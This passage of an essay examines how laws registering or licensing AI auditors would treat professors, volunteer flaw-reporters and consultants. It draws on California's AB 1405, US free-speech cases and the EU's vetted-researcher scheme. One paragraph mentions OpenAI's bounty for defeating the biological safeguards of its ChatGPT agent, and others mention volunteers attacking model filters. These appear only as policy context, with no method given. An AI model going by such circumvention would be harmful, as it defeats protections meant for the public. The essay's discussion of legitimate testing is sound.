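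The consultant will clearly have to register in California from 2029. The professor probably won't, because the study measures the tool's results, not the controls the company needs to comply with the law. The professor also has no client, whereas the law defines an AI auditor as someone who works "on behalf of a third party".

On a literal reading, the law could forbid a professor to study whether developers follow their safety frameworks, yet give the professor no way to register. In the enacted text published by CalMatters, the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person", not just to AI auditors, so it could cover unpaid research. But only AI auditors can register, and someone without a client doesn't meet the definition of one. A court would probably avoid this result by deciding that an audit is something done for a client. The agency could also settle the question in its regulations.

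The volunteer is probably safe too. The law doesn't define "audit", but reporting one flaw hardly counts as one. This would be less clear if the developer had promised those filters in its safety framework and paid volunteers to attack them.

The earlier draft, which covered only audits required by state statute, would not have applied to any of the three people. No statute required such an audit at the time, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). One supporter, Oakland Privacy, wanted the register to help businesses find qualified auditors, which is not a reason to register a professor whom nobody is trying to hire.

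The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a draft of SB 813 that contained another definition of AI auditors. That definition included academic institutions and non-profits, but only when they worked for a third party. A university laboratory could therefore have counted as an auditor if it accepted a company's commission, but a professor there could have published independent research without becoming one.

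A legislature might have a sensible reason to drop that limit, such as stopping companies from passing off paid audits as research. The last column of the table shows the effect of covering anyone who tests an AI system and reports the results.

| Person | AB 1405 in July 2025 | AB 1405 as enacted | Anyone who tests and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor with a bias study | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
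| Volunteer with a security flaw | Not covered | Probably not covered, but less clear if the developer pays | Covered |
| Consultant confirming compliance | Covered only if a statute required the audit | Covered | Covered |

The broad definition would burden volunteers most. A consultant can spread the fee and paperwork over many clients, but a volunteer may only ever report one flaw, and could avoid both by not reporting it.

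### When is an expert opinion protected speech?

American courts are usually strict with laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which is difficult. Courts are more lenient when a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. Licensing surgeons is an easy case because surgery is conduct. AI evaluation is harder to classify because evaluators both run tests and give opinions.

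In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called NIFLA, the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics to post certain notices. The court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection. It did accept that professionals may get less protection in two situations, when a law requires them to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech and when a law regulates their conduct in a way that incidentally affects what they say.

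A dispute over drone photographs then tested the second of these. Michael Jones, a self-taught drone operator in North Carolina, wanted to sell aerial maps that customers could use to take measurements. The state's board for engineers and surveyors considered this surveying, which requires a licence. To get one, someone without a surveying degree may need to work under a licensed surveyor for nine years and pass at least two examinations. The Institute for Justice, which represented Jones, says the board has pursued at least six drone companies since 2018.

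In *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*, a unanimous federal appeals court ruled for the board (Wynn, 2024). The court considered whether the speech had economic, legal, safety or health consequences, whether it took place in a traditionally public space, and whether the state was suppressing unpopular views. A map with a scale implies accuracy, and a mistake could lead a customer to build on a neighbour's land. Jones dealt with clients privately, and nobody suggested that the maps expressed dissent. The court therefore treated the licensing requirement as a rule about conduct and required only a reasonable fit with a substantial public interest. The state did not have to produce specific evidence of that fit.

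The same court had rejected a licence requirement for tour guides in Charleston, who speak on public streets and whose mistakes have no comparable consequences. Wynn also quoted a legal treatise's view that a state may require a licence to practise law but not to write a law review article. By that reasoning, a state could require a licence from the AI consultant but not from the professor.

### What *Chiles* changed

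The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) made the drone ruling harder to defend. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only conversation, not drugs or physical treatment, challenged Colorado's ban on therapy intended to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. On 31 March, the justices held by eight votes to one that the ban discriminated by viewpoint when applied to such conversations, because it let a counsellor help a young client accept a gay identity but not try to change it. They sent the case back because the lower courts had not examined the law strictly enough.

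A state can no longer defend a restriction on speech just by showing that the law mostly regulates conduct. The Supreme Court looks instead at whether the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, or whether the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. A ban on outdoor fires, for example, may incidentally stop a protester from burning a flag. A ban on unregistered AI audits does not clearly fit either description. Checking a company's compliance isn't otherwise unlawful, and whether the work counts as an audit depends partly on what the auditor's report is about.

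*Chiles* left occupational licensing in place. The majority observed that licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications, but that this doesn't entitle a state to dictate a professional's point of view. A state that wants an exception for a new kind of restriction must show persuasive historical evidence for it. Colorado failed partly because the first state bill to license counsellors dated only from 1976. A licence for AI evaluators would be about half a century newer. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting speech by subject but not by viewpoint would raise a more difficult question. A licence for AI auditors would probably raise that question.

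Three weeks later the court declined to hear Jones's appeal and a similar case about property maps in California (Suderman, 2026). Declining a case doesn't mean the court endorses the lower court's ruling. Guidry, Gedge and Knight (2026), in *Petition for Rehearing*, asked the justices to reconsider and send Jones's case back to the appeals court. They argued that Wynn's factors had nothing in common with the test in *Chiles*, and that a court applying them might even have upheld Colorado's ban. In June, MGM Law's *Drones, Maps and the First Amendment* (2026) still described the petition as a possible opening for unlicensed drone operators, though the court rarely grants such requests.

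Other courts had already diverged from the drone ruling. In August 2025 a federal appeals court sided with Lauren Richwine, who helps people in Indiana plan home funerals and whom the state wanted to require to hold a funeral director's licence. The court found that her conversations with clients were protected speech, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represented her. About a month later another appeals court considered New York's ban on practising law without a licence. Guidry and colleagues report that it treated the ban as neutral about content but still required the lower court to apply a more demanding test than Wynn had used. An AI evaluator's rights may therefore depend on the state where the case begins.

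### How a state could defend a credential

A state's best reply is that it would be regulating a service, not an opinion. The consultant applies a legal requirement to one client's affairs and signs a report that regulators and customers may rely on. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a case about investment newsletters, Justice Byron White similarly distinguished practising a profession, which involves exercising judgement for a particular client, from publishing to the public at large. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter in *Chiles*, quoted White's view that a state does not lose its power over a profession just because the work involves speech.

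This distinction separates consultants from professors and volunteers, much as California's definitions do. California's register is also easier to defend than a surveyor's licence, because an auditor only has to supply information and pay a fee. Requiring auditors to show a registration number in advertisements looks like the kind of factual disclosure that courts review more leniently under NIFLA.

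The defence would weaken if officials used the register to control auditors' conclusions. California's agency may add professional standards. A standard requiring auditors of hiring tools to examine a large enough sample would concern competence, but one forbidding them to call a tool biased unless its impact ratio fell below 0.8 would dictate an opinion, and *Chiles* would be a strong argument against it. The Supreme Court was more comfortable with malpractice suits, in which a client must prove that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury. Liability for careless work would also leave AI evaluators more room for unorthodox findings than a list of approved findings would.

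A state could avoid much of the constitutional risk by restricting which audits it accepts instead of who may do them. If it accepted only registered auditors' reports as proof of compliance, companies would have to hire registered auditors for that purpose, but anyone else could still test the same systems and publish or sell the results. Some private buyers would get poor audits from unregistered firms, but officials would not have to decide whether a professor's article was an audit.

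### Credentials that open doors

The EU's Digital Services Act uses a credential to give researchers access they would otherwise lack. A "vetted researcher" can obtain internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as harm to children or elections. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show in their application that the project needs the data and that they can keep it secure, and commit to publishing the results free of charge.

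A national regulator checks the application and sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. Detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. The status covers one research project, involves no examination, and isn't needed to criticise a platform.

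The scheme still favours people backed by institutions. Volunteers and most journalists cannot obtain the internal data, although researchers at non-profits can qualify for easier access to data that is already public. Platforms may also resist giving access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The act covers platforms and search engines, so it does not entitle anyone to examine a model that an AI company keeps private.

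AI companies mostly decide for themselves who gets access to their models. METR gained access to four leading developers' internal models through its reputation and negotiation, without an official credential. Companies also vet individuals. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could use a single method to defeat all the biological safeguards it was testing in its ChatGPT agent. It invited experts it already trusted and reviewed applications from others. This gave outsiders a legitimate way to attack the safeguards, but they had to sign a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI control what they could publish.

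A public credential could help capable researchers who don't have METR's reputation. Developers worried about leaks could rely on it instead of vetting each applicant from scratch, and a law could require them to give access to anyone who holds it. The European conditions are a better model than an examination because they address the risks of giving access and protect the right to publish.

Companies might then refuse to deal with anyone who lacked the credential, or close the accounts of researchers who tested products without it. A law could prevent this by protecting all good-faith testing of products that are already public. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies to offer this protection voluntarily, because testers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action for breaking terms of use.
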